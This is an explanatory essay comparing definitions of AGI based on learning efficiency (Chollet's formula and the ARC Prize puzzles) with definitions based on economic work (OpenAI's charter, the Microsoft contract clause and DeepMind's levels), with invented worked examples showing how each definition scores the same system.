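# Defining AGI by Learning Efficiency or by Performance: What Each Says About Impact and Risk

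## What are the two ideas of general intelligence, and what is in dispute?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that would be good at roughly the range of things people are good at, unlike a chess program, which is good only at chess. Researchers, companies and governments often use the term but don't agree on what it requires, and much of the disagreement is between two kinds of definition. Under an efficiency definition, a system is more intelligent the less experience it needs to learn new skills. Under a performance definition, all that matters is what a system can do, regardless of how it gained the ability. The best-known performance definitions use paid human work as the standard and are called economic-work definitions.

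### One system, two verdicts

Suppose a system does most office jobs well. It closes a company's monthly accounts, drafts its contracts, answers its customers and maintains its software, all with little supervision, and managers who compare its work with that of experienced staff usually prefer the system's. To teach it bookkeeping, its developers needed more worked examples than a bookkeeper would see in thousands of working lifetimes, and they needed as many again for contracts. When the company moves into a line of business for which nobody has prepared examples, a new employee is useful within a week or two, but the system is useless there until its developers have gathered another very large set of examples.

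Whether the imagined system counts as AGI depends on the definition. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and the system qualifies if manual labor is excluded. *ARC-AGI Series*, a web page from ARC Prize, an organization that runs puzzle tests for AI, instead defines AGI as a system that can match the learning efficiency of humans. By that standard, the imagined system falls short by a factor of thousands. ARC Prize agrees that automating most valuable work is a useful goal but denies that it measures intelligence.

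The two judges can agree on the quality of the system's accounts, the number of examples and its inability to handle the new line of business, and still give opposite verdicts, so more testing would not settle their disagreement. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, makes this point about three prominent definitions of AGI, which he describes as three different quantities rather than three estimates of one. He also applied the main families of definition to the common claim that existing systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim could hold only under a definition based on task performance. It did not hold under the efficiency definition, and it could not be judged under the economic-work definition without evidence that machines were actually replacing labor. He did all the scoring himself,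 on evidence from 2024 and 2025, so the verdicts are dated, but the disagreement among definitions is still useful.

Something close to the imagined case happened in February 2026. *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature* by Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), answered yes. *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes their view that "by reasonable standards" generally intelligent artificial systems already exist. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply on Gary Marcus's newsletter, accepted that language models score well on benchmarks and have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. But it argued that performance on individual tasks is not sufficient evidence of general intelligence, and that Chen and colleagues had reached their verdict by redefining the term.

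Part of the dispute is about the word "AGI", and using a separate term for each idea would settle that part. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects both definitions as inconsistent, because economically valuable tasks are only a subset of tasks and because François Chollet, the leading efficiency theorist, concedes that human cognition is "general" only in a limited sense. The two sides also disagree about the future. People who judge a system by its present output tend to expect that output to continue, while people who judge it by how it learns expect trouble wherever new situations differ from the training data. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper behind the efficiency definition, Chollet accepts task performance as the right measure when the task as originally specified is all anyone wants from the system, but thinks it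 inadequate when the system must handle situations its creators did not plan for. How often such situations arise in real work, research and attacks is an empirical question that no definition can settle.

### Where a current model's skill comes from

The imagined system is an exaggerated version of a large language model, the kind of AI behind today's chatbots and coding assistants. A large language model is a neural network, a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, that together turn input text into output text. Developers set these weights in two main stages.

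In pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the weights slightly so that a similar prediction would be better next time. This process repeats over trillions of tokens. It takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 experts. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, the technical document for a model released in June 2026, describes the training data only in general terms: public material from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data, which is text that computers generated for training.

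The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel estimates in *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026) that a person who hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Even the low end of that range is about 50,000 times what a person takes in by adulthood. The training data covers everything the model can do, not just one trade, but "thousands of lifetimes" still seems a modest assumption.

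Pretraining gives a model broad knowledge but doesn't make it very reliable at any particular job. The second stage, post-training, makes it more reliable. Developers show the model good examples of the work they want, and they also use reinforcement learning, a method that rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. In a programming exercise with an automatic check, for example, the model makes many attempts, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make attempts like those that pass more likely. Patel says this takes hundreds to thousands of attempts per exercise, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. The model must also succeed occasionally from the start, because otherwise there is nothing to reward. Patel argues that this is one reason AI companies pay human experts to write sample solutions and grading rubrics for one narrow skill after another. He found recruiters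 advertising for people to turn old documents into polished Word files. It is hard to check how well this describes any particular company, because developers publish little about their training.

Then people start using the model, and its weights mostly stop changing. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* illustrates the usual sequence with an invented coding assistant, CodeBot. Its developers train it on code up to a cutoff date, freeze the weights, evaluate it and release it, and people then use that same version for months. Instead of changing lastingly, a model relies on a context window, the text it can draw on at one time: the user's instructions, documents, the conversation so far and the model's own intermediate reasoning. *Teaching AI to learn*, from the AI news site Transformer, puts the largest windows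 at several companies at one to two million tokens. Two million tokens is about 25 novels. The window empties when a session ends, although many products save notes in a separate database and put them back into the window later.

Developers can still adjust a released model with further training, which is why "mostly" belongs in the description. Current systems lack continual learning, meaning lasting improvement from experience after deployment. A long-standing obstacle is that training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it had already learned, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting.

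Models can, however, adapt quickly within the context window. Given three letters in a firm's house style, a model can write a fourth without any change to its weights. Frank (2023), writing in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, noted that this ability seemed to emerge only at very large scales of training data, whereas children reason flexibly about new tasks after far less. The fast learning in the window is therefore a product of slow learning during training, and whether a language model is an efficient learner depends on whether one counts the training data or only the examples in the prompt.

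### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet distinguishes skill, priors, experience and generalization. Skill is how well a system performs a given task. Priors are the knowledge a learner has before it meets the task. Experience is the relevant, new information it then receives about the task, so a page that repeats what it already knows adds none. Generalization is the ability to handle situations that differ from those encountered before, and it comes in degrees. A program that can sort new photographs of cats and dogs after seeing thousands of labeled ones generalizes locally. A robot that could enter any kitchen and make a cup of coffee would generalize broadly. People can generalize further still, to tasks that share only abstract features with anything they have done.

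A trainee bookkeeper's priors include arithmetic, reading and some idea of what a debt is. Her experience is a few months of ledgers, and her skill is the accuracy of the accounts she produces. If a pretrained language model gets the same ledgers, its priors include everything it absorbed in training, perhaps even every bookkeeping manual on the internet. It may need only one example to match her, but with those priors, that is poor evidence of how well it learns. In Chollet's terms, developers can "buy" skill with unlimited priors or unlimited training data, which hides how well the system generalizes.

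Psychologists have a similar, older distinction between crystallized and fluid ability, which Chollet traces to Raymond Cattell's theory of intelligence. Crystallized ability is competence from past learning, such as vocabulary or the rules of double-entry accounting. Fluid ability is the capacity to reason through an unfamiliar problem and adapt to it. The imagined office system has a lot of crystallized ability and very little fluid ability.

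We seldom need to choose between the two ideas when judging people. Humans can get skill only by learning, so their skill is good evidence of learning ability. A strong chess player, for example, must have learned the game and can presumably learn other things. Chollet objects that this inference does not carry over to a machine that reached the same skill by another route, and I think that much is hard to dispute. AI research had both ideas from early on. In 1968, Marvin Minsky defined the field as making machines perform tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy's view, as later paraphrased, was that machines should do tasks they had never seen and that nobody had prepared them for.

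The distinction is harder to draw in an actual model than in theory. When a model picks up a house style from three sample letters, it looks like fluid ability, but the model is relying on patterns stored in pretraining. A large enough stock of stored skill may also include some skill at learning, though how much has to be measured.

### Four meanings of "efficiency"

People in this debate use "efficiency" to mean at least four things, which causes much confusion. The imagined system is efficient in some of these senses and inefficient in others.

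| What one counts | The question | The imagined office system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data used in training | How much experience went into the weights? | Thousands of lifetimes for each trade |
| Experience used on a new task | How many examples or attempts does an unfamiliar task take? | Far more than a new employee needs |
| Computation | How many calculations does training take, or a single job? | Enormous for training, perhaps modest for one invoice |
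| Money | What does the finished work cost? | Possibly less than a salary, if many customers share the training bill |

The top two rows are both forms of learning efficiency, which is how little experience a system needs to reach a given level of skill. They differ in whether they count everything the developers put into the system or only the experience it gets once it starts the new task. Chollet's formal measure, skill-acquisition efficiency, counts both a system's priors and its experience against it. He treats computation, time and energy as separate factors that a definition of intelligence could include.

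These quantities can also be traded for one another. Reinforcement learning uses computation to produce training data, because the model learns from its attempts that pass the check. Low cost also doesn't imply that a system learned from little data. ARC Prize reported that the top entry in its 2025 contest solved 24% of a hidden set of puzzles at $0.20 per puzzle, but we can't tell from that price how much data went into building the entry. From here on, "learning efficiency" refers only to how much experience a system needs, not to computation or cost, and the text specifies whether that experience is in training or on the new task where the difference matters.

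### The thesis

Someone who studies intelligence wants to know how a mind turns limited experience into competence. The imagined system would disappoint them because it has the competence without much of that process. Someone responsible for public safety wants to know what the same system can do, and to whom. This suggests that learning efficiency matters less for safety than for the science of intelligence.

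There is some support for treating the two purposes separately. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which uses the cognitive abilities of well-educated people as its standard, presents its measure as one of human-level AI, not "economy-level" AI, and not as a direct predictor of automation. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quoted in a Transformer article, thinks language models stuck near their current level without continual learning would still have a "transformational impact". But the same article also gives a reason for doubt, which is that much of human workers' value comes from learning gradually on the job. The thesis therefore needs to be tested against particular effects.

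For labor, the issue is whether a data-hungry system, which may become highly skilled but needs far more experience than a person to do so, could replace most workers. That depends heavily on how much of a job falls within a static distribution, an unchanging range of situations in which past examples cover future cases.

People also disagree about whether such a system can invent things. ARC Prize maintains that only humans are capable of open-ended innovation and discovery, which is hard to reconcile with the mathematics problems that AI has solved, as even the reply to Chen and colleagues acknowledged. The answer matters beyond science because, as Patel describes their plan, AI companies intend to automate AI research first and then have the automated researchers solve the problem of inefficient learning. If that worked, the inefficiency would be temporary.

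A mistake about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of mass death or a lasting loss of human control over society, would do the most harm. An attack might require only stored skill, such as the ability to write malicious code or explain a laboratory procedure. Taking control of a society that is fighting back might require adapting quickly to circumstances that no training data covered. If most of the worst harms require such adaptation, learning efficiency matters for safety and the thesis is wrong.

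## What does it mean to define intelligence as efficient learning?

Chollet's 2019 paper gives the fullest efficiency definition, and his case for it starts with games. In the 1970s many researchers thought a machine would need most of what people call thinking to play championship chess, because people reach that level by planning, learning and studying. By Chollet's account, when IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, researchers had learned how to build a chess machine but little, if anything, about human cognition.

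His newer example is OpenAI Five, which played the team video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players. Once the public could play against it, within days players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it. It had learned only a restricted version of the game, with 16 of the more than 100 characters.

### Why skill is the wrong measure

Chollet explains such cases with a very simple program, a lookup table. Its developers record a huge number of situations from a video game and store a good move for each one. In a new situation, the program finds the most similar stored situation and plays its move. With enough recordings, the program can master any game for which its developers can generate unlimited data. But its ability to generalize depends entirely on the rule for judging similarity, so more recordings add skill without making the program better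 at handling something different.

Developers can get the same result with built-in knowledge. An engineer who works out how to solve a certain kind of IQ puzzle can write the method as a program that will pass the test, but the intelligence involved is the engineer's. Chollet concludes that skill at a task does not by itself demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is to learn a broad range of new tasks.

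In 2019 he thought that deep learning models, which include today's language models, were conceptually similar to the lookup table. His side has since revised that view. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on the organization's newest puzzles, credits recent reasoning models with some fluid intelligence but maintains that they still need extensive knowledge of a domain before they can reason well in it. The objection to using skill as a measure depends only on skill having more than one possible source, not on how current models work.

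### The learner and the program it produces

Chollet's formal definition distinguishes the "intelligent system", which does the learning, from the "skill program" it produces, which is a fixed procedure for one task. People usually call both by the same name. In his example, an algorithm that trains neural networks to play games is the intelligent system, and the finished network for one game is the skill program.

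At each step of training, the task presents a situation, such as a chess position. The intelligent system writes a skill program, the program responds to the situation, and the task returns a score and some feedback. The intelligent system then updates itself and writes a new program for the next situation. When training ends, the last program responds to a new series of situations without help from the system that wrote it. Its skill is its average score on that series. Skill is therefore a property of the program, while intelligence is a property of the system that wrote it.

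A language model fits this scheme in two ways, and the choice between them greatly affects the score. The training algorithm could be the intelligent system and the released model its skill program. Or the released model could itself be the intelligent system, since it can work out a procedure for a new task from a few examples in its context window.

### The formula, term by term

The formula gives a system a score on each task and then averages over a chosen set of tasks, which Chollet calls the scope. With small changes of notation, the score on one task is:

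**ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E)**

The task value, ω, is how much the person measuring intelligence cares about the task. Chollet calls the choice of values subjective. To measure humanlike intelligence, one would give high values to tasks that matter to people and zero to the rest.

The skill threshold, θ, is the level of skill that counts as solving the task. Because it is fixed in advance, systems are compared on how they reach that level and get no extra credit for exceeding it.

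C is a curriculum, meaning one possible sequence of training situations, responses and feedback. Its probability is p(C). The sum, Σ, covers only the curricula that get the system to the threshold. A system that reaches the threshold in half its training runs scores roughly half as high as one that always reaches it.

The other three terms use algorithmic complexity, a computer science term for the length of the shortest program that produces a given thing. A related quantity is the length of the shortest program that produces it from something else one already has. This length is small for two nearly identical programs, because a few lines will turn one into the other.

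Generalization difficulty (GD) applies this idea to training and testing. It starts from the shortest program that would have performed perfectly in training, plus everything the developers built into the system at the start. GD is the length of the additional program needed to turn these into a good enough solution for the test, divided by the length of that solution. It ranges from 0 to 1. The shortest program that fits the training data often does poorly when the test data differ, which Chollet illustrates with points on a line. In training, −0.75 is labeled false and 0.15 is labeled true, so the short rule "anything above zero is true" works. The rule fails on the test point, −0.1, which is true. A longer program that stored both training points and copied the label of the nearer one would have labeled it correctly.

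Priors, P, is the share of the solution that the system has before training starts. P also ranges from 0 to 1 and counts only relevant knowledge. For example, knowing the rivers of Peru would barely lower a bookkeeping system's measured intelligence.

Experience, E, is the relevant new information that the system receives during training. Each step adds the amount by which a perfect learner in the system's position could have reduced its uncertainty about the solution. If a fast learner absorbs everything it needs in 10 steps and a slow learner needs 90 more steps of the same material, E includes only the first 10 steps for the fast learner, even if the lesson continues, and all 100 for the slow one. E has no upper limit because a slow learner can receive the same information many times before absorbing it.

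No general procedure can find the shortest program that does a job, so nobody can calculate these scores exactly. Chollet proposed using computable approximations, but acknowledged that he had no figures for the generalization difficulty of his own first set of puzzles.

### Two bookkeepers

This example uses invented numbers to show how the formula behaves. Suppose two systems learn to file invoices under the right accounts, and both end up at the threshold of 90% filed correctly. They start with the same priors, but the slow system needs 1,000 times as much experience as the fast one. The last column shows what happens to the fast system if its training set includes near-copies of the test invoices.

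| | Fast learner | Slow learner | Fast learner, near-copies in training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Task value (ω) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Skill threshold (θ) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Generalization difficulty (GD) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.005 |
| Priors (P) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Experience (E) | 0.3 | 300 | 0.8 |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.0015 | 0.0045 |
| Invoices filed correctly | 90% | 90% | 90% |

(All three reach the threshold every time, so the probabilities add up to 1.)

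A manager who saw only the filed invoices could not tell the two systems apart, but their scores differ by a factor of about 600. The fast learner scores 0.9 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 0.9, and the slow learner scores 0.9 × 0.5 / 300.2, or about 0.0015. The factor is 600 rather than 1,000 because the denominator also includes the priors, which are the same for both.

Training on near-copies of the test invoices cuts the fast learner's score by a factor of 200, though it learns just as well as before. Most of the drop comes from lower generalization difficulty, because a program that fits the training invoices now needs hardly any change to pass the test. The near-copies also contain more of the answer, which raises experience to 0.8. If the training set covered the test completely, generalization difficulty would be zero, so every system would score zero and the test would not measure learning at all.

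ARC Prize believes that something like this happened to its first two sets of puzzles. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles and solve them, check the answers, train on the reasoning that worked, and repeat until there are millions of examples. A model trained this way has little left to work out during the test. As evidence, ARC Prize reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, while solving a puzzle, correctly matched the puzzle's numbers to colors, though the prompt didn't say which number stood for which color. This is good evidence that the puzzles were well represented in the training data, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score depended on them or whether Google prepared for the test on purpose.

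The example also shows that the score depends on where one draws the line between the system and its training. Suppose the slow learner is a language model that got nearly all of its 300 units of experience from pretraining. If one instead treats the pretrained model as the starting point, its priors might be 0.9, and it might need only 0.05 more experience to reach the threshold. Generalization difficulty could be at most 0.1, since the starting system already has the other nine-tenths of the solution. The same model would then score at most 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.95, or about 0.095, which is still low but about 60 times higher than before. Pretraining counts against the model either way, but it can count for much more as experience, which has no upper limit, than as priors, which cannot exceed 1.

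### From the formula to a definition of AGI

The formula gives a score for intelligence but sets no threshold for AGI. ARC Prize sets the threshold at human efficiency. Its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human. Because this definition covers what a system could learn, a system that had not yet been taught anything could meet it, even if it could not yet do a routine task such as filing an invoice.

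ARC Prize accepts automation as a useful goal but rejects the economic-work definition for Chollet's reason, that developers can give a system skill at particular tasks by supplying enough training data or built-in knowledge. This is an objection to measuring intelligence by work, and it leaves open how much such a system would change the economy. *ARC-AGI-3* predicts that AI agents will transform software engineering and eventually most of the economy, though it says current agents are not AGI.

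Nobody can compute the formula, so ARC Prize uses a practical substitute. Its newest puzzles are small games without instructions, and it measures action efficiency, the number of moves a system needs to work out and complete an unfamiliar game. *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) describes this as a conversion ratio between information from the environment and the player's behavior. Blind trial and error may eventually succeed, but it takes many moves. The count excludes training data and any reasoning between moves. The designers try to limit the advantage of prior knowledge by keeping language, numbers and familiar symbols out of the games and by making each game unlike existing ones.

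Action efficiency therefore measures only part of what Chollet defined, and ARC Prize treats it that way. When GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of levels, ARC Prize called this a milestone but did not declare the model AGI, noting that the games are closed-ended and much simpler than the real world. Aguilera Briones had already argued that tests of the efficiency definition may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence, though he thinks the definition has the strength of being hard to satisfy just by adding training data.

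### What the definition is for

Chollet intended his definition as a target for research. He wrote that many definitions could be valid in different contexts and that he was not seeking consensus. If researchers aim for skill, they will take whatever shortcut produces it, and they may end up with another narrow system like Deep Blue. A target that penalizes heavy use of data and built-in knowledge should push them toward systems that adapt.

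His other purpose was to compare learners fairly, especially people and machines. He requires that both learners be able to learn the same tasks and reach the same level of skill, and says they should start with similar priors. The more intelligent learner is then the one that needs less experience to reach that level. Comparing their best performances, as in a match between a champion and a machine, does not count as comparing their intelligence. He suggests, for example, measuring how much practice a system trained on Dota 2 needs to become good at League of Legends, a similar game that the system's developers did not know it would be tested on.

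The definition can serve both purposes without an answer to which priors people are born with or whether any intelligence is fully general. Psychologists have not settled the first question, and Chollet himself doubts that full generality exists.

### The definition as a guide to impact

The formula weights each task by its value, and an economist could set those values by wages, so that bookkeeping counted for more than chess. The result would still not predict economic effects, because the formula divides by priors and experience and so measures a rate, the skill gained per unit of relevant information. A system's effects on its users, its competitors or the victims of an attack come from the skill it has.

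Chollet distinguishes a learner from the skill program it writes, which suggests that a program's effects don't depend on how efficiently its learner learned. A company that automates its accounts uses a skill program. If a fast learner and a slow learner wrote the same program, both copies would be equally good at filing invoices or finding a security flaw in a bank's software.

A high task value also doesn't raise the score when training has covered the test. If filing invoices had a value of one million instead of 1 and no generalization difficulty, the score would still be zero. A system that had learned every existing occupation from near-copies of the work could replace the whole workforce and still score close to zero, even on a scale weighted by wages. That score may well be right as a measure of intelligence, but it would be useless as a forecast of unemployment.

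The rate also doesn't measure how quickly a system learns in calendar time. A system can learn very little from each game and still improve quickly if it plays enough games at once. When Chollet described OpenAI's 45,000 years of Dota 2 practice, the company was less than four years old. He lists time efficiency as a separate kind of efficiency that one could add to the formula. Time efficiency is more important to anyone worried about how soon a system will acquire a dangerous skill.

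In a 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host asked Chollet why a model should have to handle unfamiliar situations if its training could include everything. Chollet answered that nobody can train a system in advance on everything it will meet, because the world changes every day. He added that the space of possible tasks is infinite, so a system trained on millions of them has seen "zero percent" of it. On this view, a system's existing skills become less useful as the world changes, and what it can eventually do depends on its ability to learn.

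The point about infinity is weaker than it sounds, because a system only needs to handle the tasks that come up, and those may be heavily concentrated in a small part of all possible tasks. Chollet makes a similar point in his 2019 paper about a theorem that no problem-solving method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. He notes that the theorem treats every problem as equally likely, but that isn't true of the problems that matter in practice in our universe.

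The argument that the world changes is much better. Stored skills do need renewing, but the AI system doesn't have to renew them efficiently or by itself, because its developers can collect new examples and retrain it. Chollet would reply that the adaptability then lies partly in the developers, and by his definition he would be right. But people who compete with the product or are harmed by it are affected by what the developers and the system do together.

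Impact then depends on how fast the world changes compared with how long retraining takes. Suppose new kinds of case replace 10% of a job's work each year, and developers need six months to gather examples of each new kind and retrain the system. At any moment, the system will be unprepared for about 5% of the work. If they need two years, the figure is about 20%. A system that learned from fewer examples would shorten the delay. Developers could also shorten it by paying more people to write examples or by generating them by computer, but neither would raise the system's score for intelligence.

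## What does it mean to define AGI by the work it can do?

The term AGI has been tied to work from the start. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, trace it to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. He meant systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. OpenAI's 2018 charter narrowed this to paid work, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", which is now the best-known definition based on economic work.

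This definition is much more practical than Chollet's formula because applying it doesn't require estimating a system's priors or how much the system learned from each example. But nearly every word of the definition has more than one reasonable reading.

### The charter, phrase by phrase

"Highly autonomous" doesn't specify how much supervision is allowed. If a system drafts contracts and a lawyer approves each one in two minutes, some people would call the system autonomous and others would call it a drafting tool. Supervision also depends partly on people's choices. A regulator may require an accountant to sign accounts that the system could have closed alone, and on a strict reading of the definition, that rule would keep the system from counting as AGI.

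"Outperform humans" could mean outperforming the average worker in a trade, the best one, or an adult picked at random, who can't do most skilled jobs. The comparison could also be on quality, speed or price. Ben Goertzel, who helped popularize the term AGI, tried OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (September 2026), that it does nothing he couldn't do himself, but does it faster. By his account, Astra outperforms him on speed but not on quality. Employers might also replace people with a system that does slightly worse work at a hundredth of the price.

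A definition of AGI as a system that can do "most" work must specify whether it counts tasks or jobs. A job consists of many tasks, so a system that could do nine-tenths of the tasks in every occupation could do most tasks but no whole job.

The obvious measure of "economically valuable" work is pay, which leaves out unpaid work such as raising one's own children or nursing a parent. Morris and colleagues add that some tasks we associate with intelligence, such as artistic creativity, may have no well-defined economic value. OpenAI's charter doesn't exclude physical work, but they suspect the company didn't mean to include it, because it closed its robotics division in 2021.

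The charter also doesn't specify which year's work counts. Most people worked on the land two centuries ago, so a fleet of driverless tractors and harvesters might do most of the economically valuable work of 1800, yet nobody would call it AGI. If the test instead uses the jobs of the year in which it takes place, the standard keeps changing, because people move into whatever work the machines can't do.

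Finally, a system may be able to do the work without being used for it. Morris and colleagues object that defining AGI by economic value seems to require deployment, since a system produces no such value until someone uses it. Law, ethics or custom could delay the use of a fully capable system for years.

### One system that passes and fails

Suppose a hypothetical economy needs 100 hours of work a day, of three kinds, and a new system outperforms people at only one of them, desk work.

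| Kind of work | Hours | Pay per hour | Total pay | Does the system outperform people? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Desk work | 40 | $50 | $2,000 | Yes |
| Building, cleaning and care | 50 | $20 | $1,000 | No |
| Negotiation, therapy and senior management | 10 | $60 | $600 | No |

If we weight by hours, the system outperforms people at 40% of the work and is not AGI. If we weight by pay, it outperforms them at work that earns $2,000 of the $3,600 total, or 56%, and is AGI. If we leave out physical work, it is AGI on either weighting, because it outperforms people at work that makes up 80% of the remaining hours and 77% of the remaining pay.

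Suppose that employers start using the system and competition from it pushes the pay for desk work down to $15 an hour. Desk work is then worth $600 out of $2,200, or 27%, so the system fails on the pay weighting too, even though it performs as well as before. It would still pass if we had fixed the weights at the old wages. If the test instead counts only the work employers have actually given the system, and they have given it a quarter of the desk work, it has 10% of the hours and fails however well it performs.

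The choice of weighting should depend on the question. A labor ministry worried about how many people will lose work should count hours or workers, and a finance ministry worried about income tax should count pay. A forecast of when AGI will arrive "by OpenAI's definition" doesn't mean much until the forecaster has made these choices.

### The definition in a contract

OpenAI and Microsoft had to settle such questions because their business agreement depended on the answer. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI intended to license it only "pre-AGI technologies". *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) describes the resulting provision, under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's own board would decide when that had happened (Goldman, 2024, *OpenAI announced a new scale to track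 AI progress*), so OpenAI would both make the declaration and stand to gain from it. Aguilera Briones regards this kind of conflict of interest as a defect in a public standard, whatever the definition's technical merits.

In December 2024, The Information, a news site quoted by Willison, reported that an undisclosed 2023 agreement set a much more concrete test. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had developed systems that could generate about $100 billion in profits, the maximum total its earliest investors were entitled to.

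Accountants can measure profit, but it is a poor proxy for the ability to do work. A system could do most of the world's paid work and earn little if several rivals sold equally good systems and competition drove prices down to cost. A system that only placed advertisements, meanwhile, might earn $100 billion. The test also still required some judgment, because it depended on what the systems were able to earn, and the parties could disagree about that until the systems had earned it.

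*The next chapter of the Microsoft–OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2025) announced in October that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. The announcement gave no criterion for the panel to apply. It also made a declaration less important, because Microsoft would keep its rights to models and products through 2032, including models built after AGI. Microsoft's exclusive right to offer OpenAI's models through its cloud service and its share of OpenAI's revenue would still last only until the panel verified AGI. Its access to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first.

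The panel's role lasted about six months. On April 27, 2026, *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Willison reads that phrase as the end of the AGI clause, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reports that the clause is gone. The companies now use calendar dates and a cap in place of a definition of AGI.

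A contract needs a single moment when rights transfer, but a system's ability to do paid work grows gradually and unevenly. The clause's failure is good evidence that the economic-work definition makes a bad trigger. It is weaker evidence against using the definition to track progress, since that would only require following the percentage of paid work a system can do as it rises.

### OpenAI's stages and its 2026 principles

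OpenAI had itself tried a graded scale. In July 2024 Bloomberg reported that the company had shown its staff five levels, which Goldman lists:

1. Chatbots that hold a conversation
2. Systems that solve problems at a human level
3. Agents that take actions
4. Systems that help with invention
5. Systems that do the work of an entire organization

Executives said OpenAI was on the first level and close to the second, which they described as the ability to solve basic problems as well as a person with a doctorate who has no tools. Goldman noticed that the list did not include the term AGI.

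Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later explained why the company preferred levels. In January 2025 he called AGI "a very sloppy term" and said of the five levels that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold*. When an interviewer asked him that August whether the new GPT-5 model brought the world closer to AGI, he replied that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to a CNBC story reprinted by Newsio (2025). *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley's latest vibe shift* (Goldman, 2025) points out that he had been eager to present AGI as imminent earlier that year. Aguilera Briones adds that OpenAI kept raising capital on the promise of building AGI.

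The levels describe progress more precisely than a yes or no, but it isn't clear that systems will reach them in order. A system might help mathematicians find a new proof, a fourth-level task, and still be too unreliable to book a business trip, a third-level task. Only the fifth level resembles the charter definition.

Altman's *Our principles* (2026), published in April, the day before the new Microsoft terms, kept AGI in OpenAI's mission but didn't define it. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) described a shift of focus from the safety of future AGI toward present questions of power and prosperity. OpenAI's charter had pledged that if a safety-conscious project with good values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. The charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical condition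 for doing so. *Our principles* doesn't repeat this pledge. Altman instead expects that OpenAI will sometimes need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. This avoids the problem of defining AGI, but it also gives outsiders no way to tell when that cooperation is needed.

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". According to *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026), he personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to judge. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that Brockman, when asked whether this was a formal declaration, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept" that no longer triggered anything in a contract. Because no payment depended on the claim any longer, Brockman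 could make it freely, and it is weak evidence of how much paid work Astra can do.

### Google DeepMind's levels of AGI

Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer the most developed performance definition. They examined nine earlier definitions, including the charter's, and drew six principles from them.

- **Capabilities, not processes.** A definition should concern what a system can do. It need not think as people do or be conscious.
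- **Generality and performance.** Breadth matters only together with quality. A model that will attempt any calculation but often gets it wrong falls short.
- **Cognitive tasks, including metacognitive ones.** Metacognitive tasks include learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help. Physical ability adds to generality but is not a requirement.
- **Potential, not deployment.** Showing that a system can do the tasks is enough, whether or not anyone employs it.
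- **Realistic tasks.** Tests should use tasks that people value in real life, and value here includes social and artistic value.
- **A path, not an endpoint.** Levels are more useful than a single finish line, much as they are for self-driving cars.

The resulting grid has two columns, for narrow and general systems, and six rows for performance. The examples in it date from 2023.

| Level | Threshold | Narrow systems | General systems |
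| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | People working through an online task marketplace |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT and its rivals |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri | None yet |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, which corrects writing | None yet |
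| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None yet |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every person | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None yet; the authors call this artificial superintelligence |

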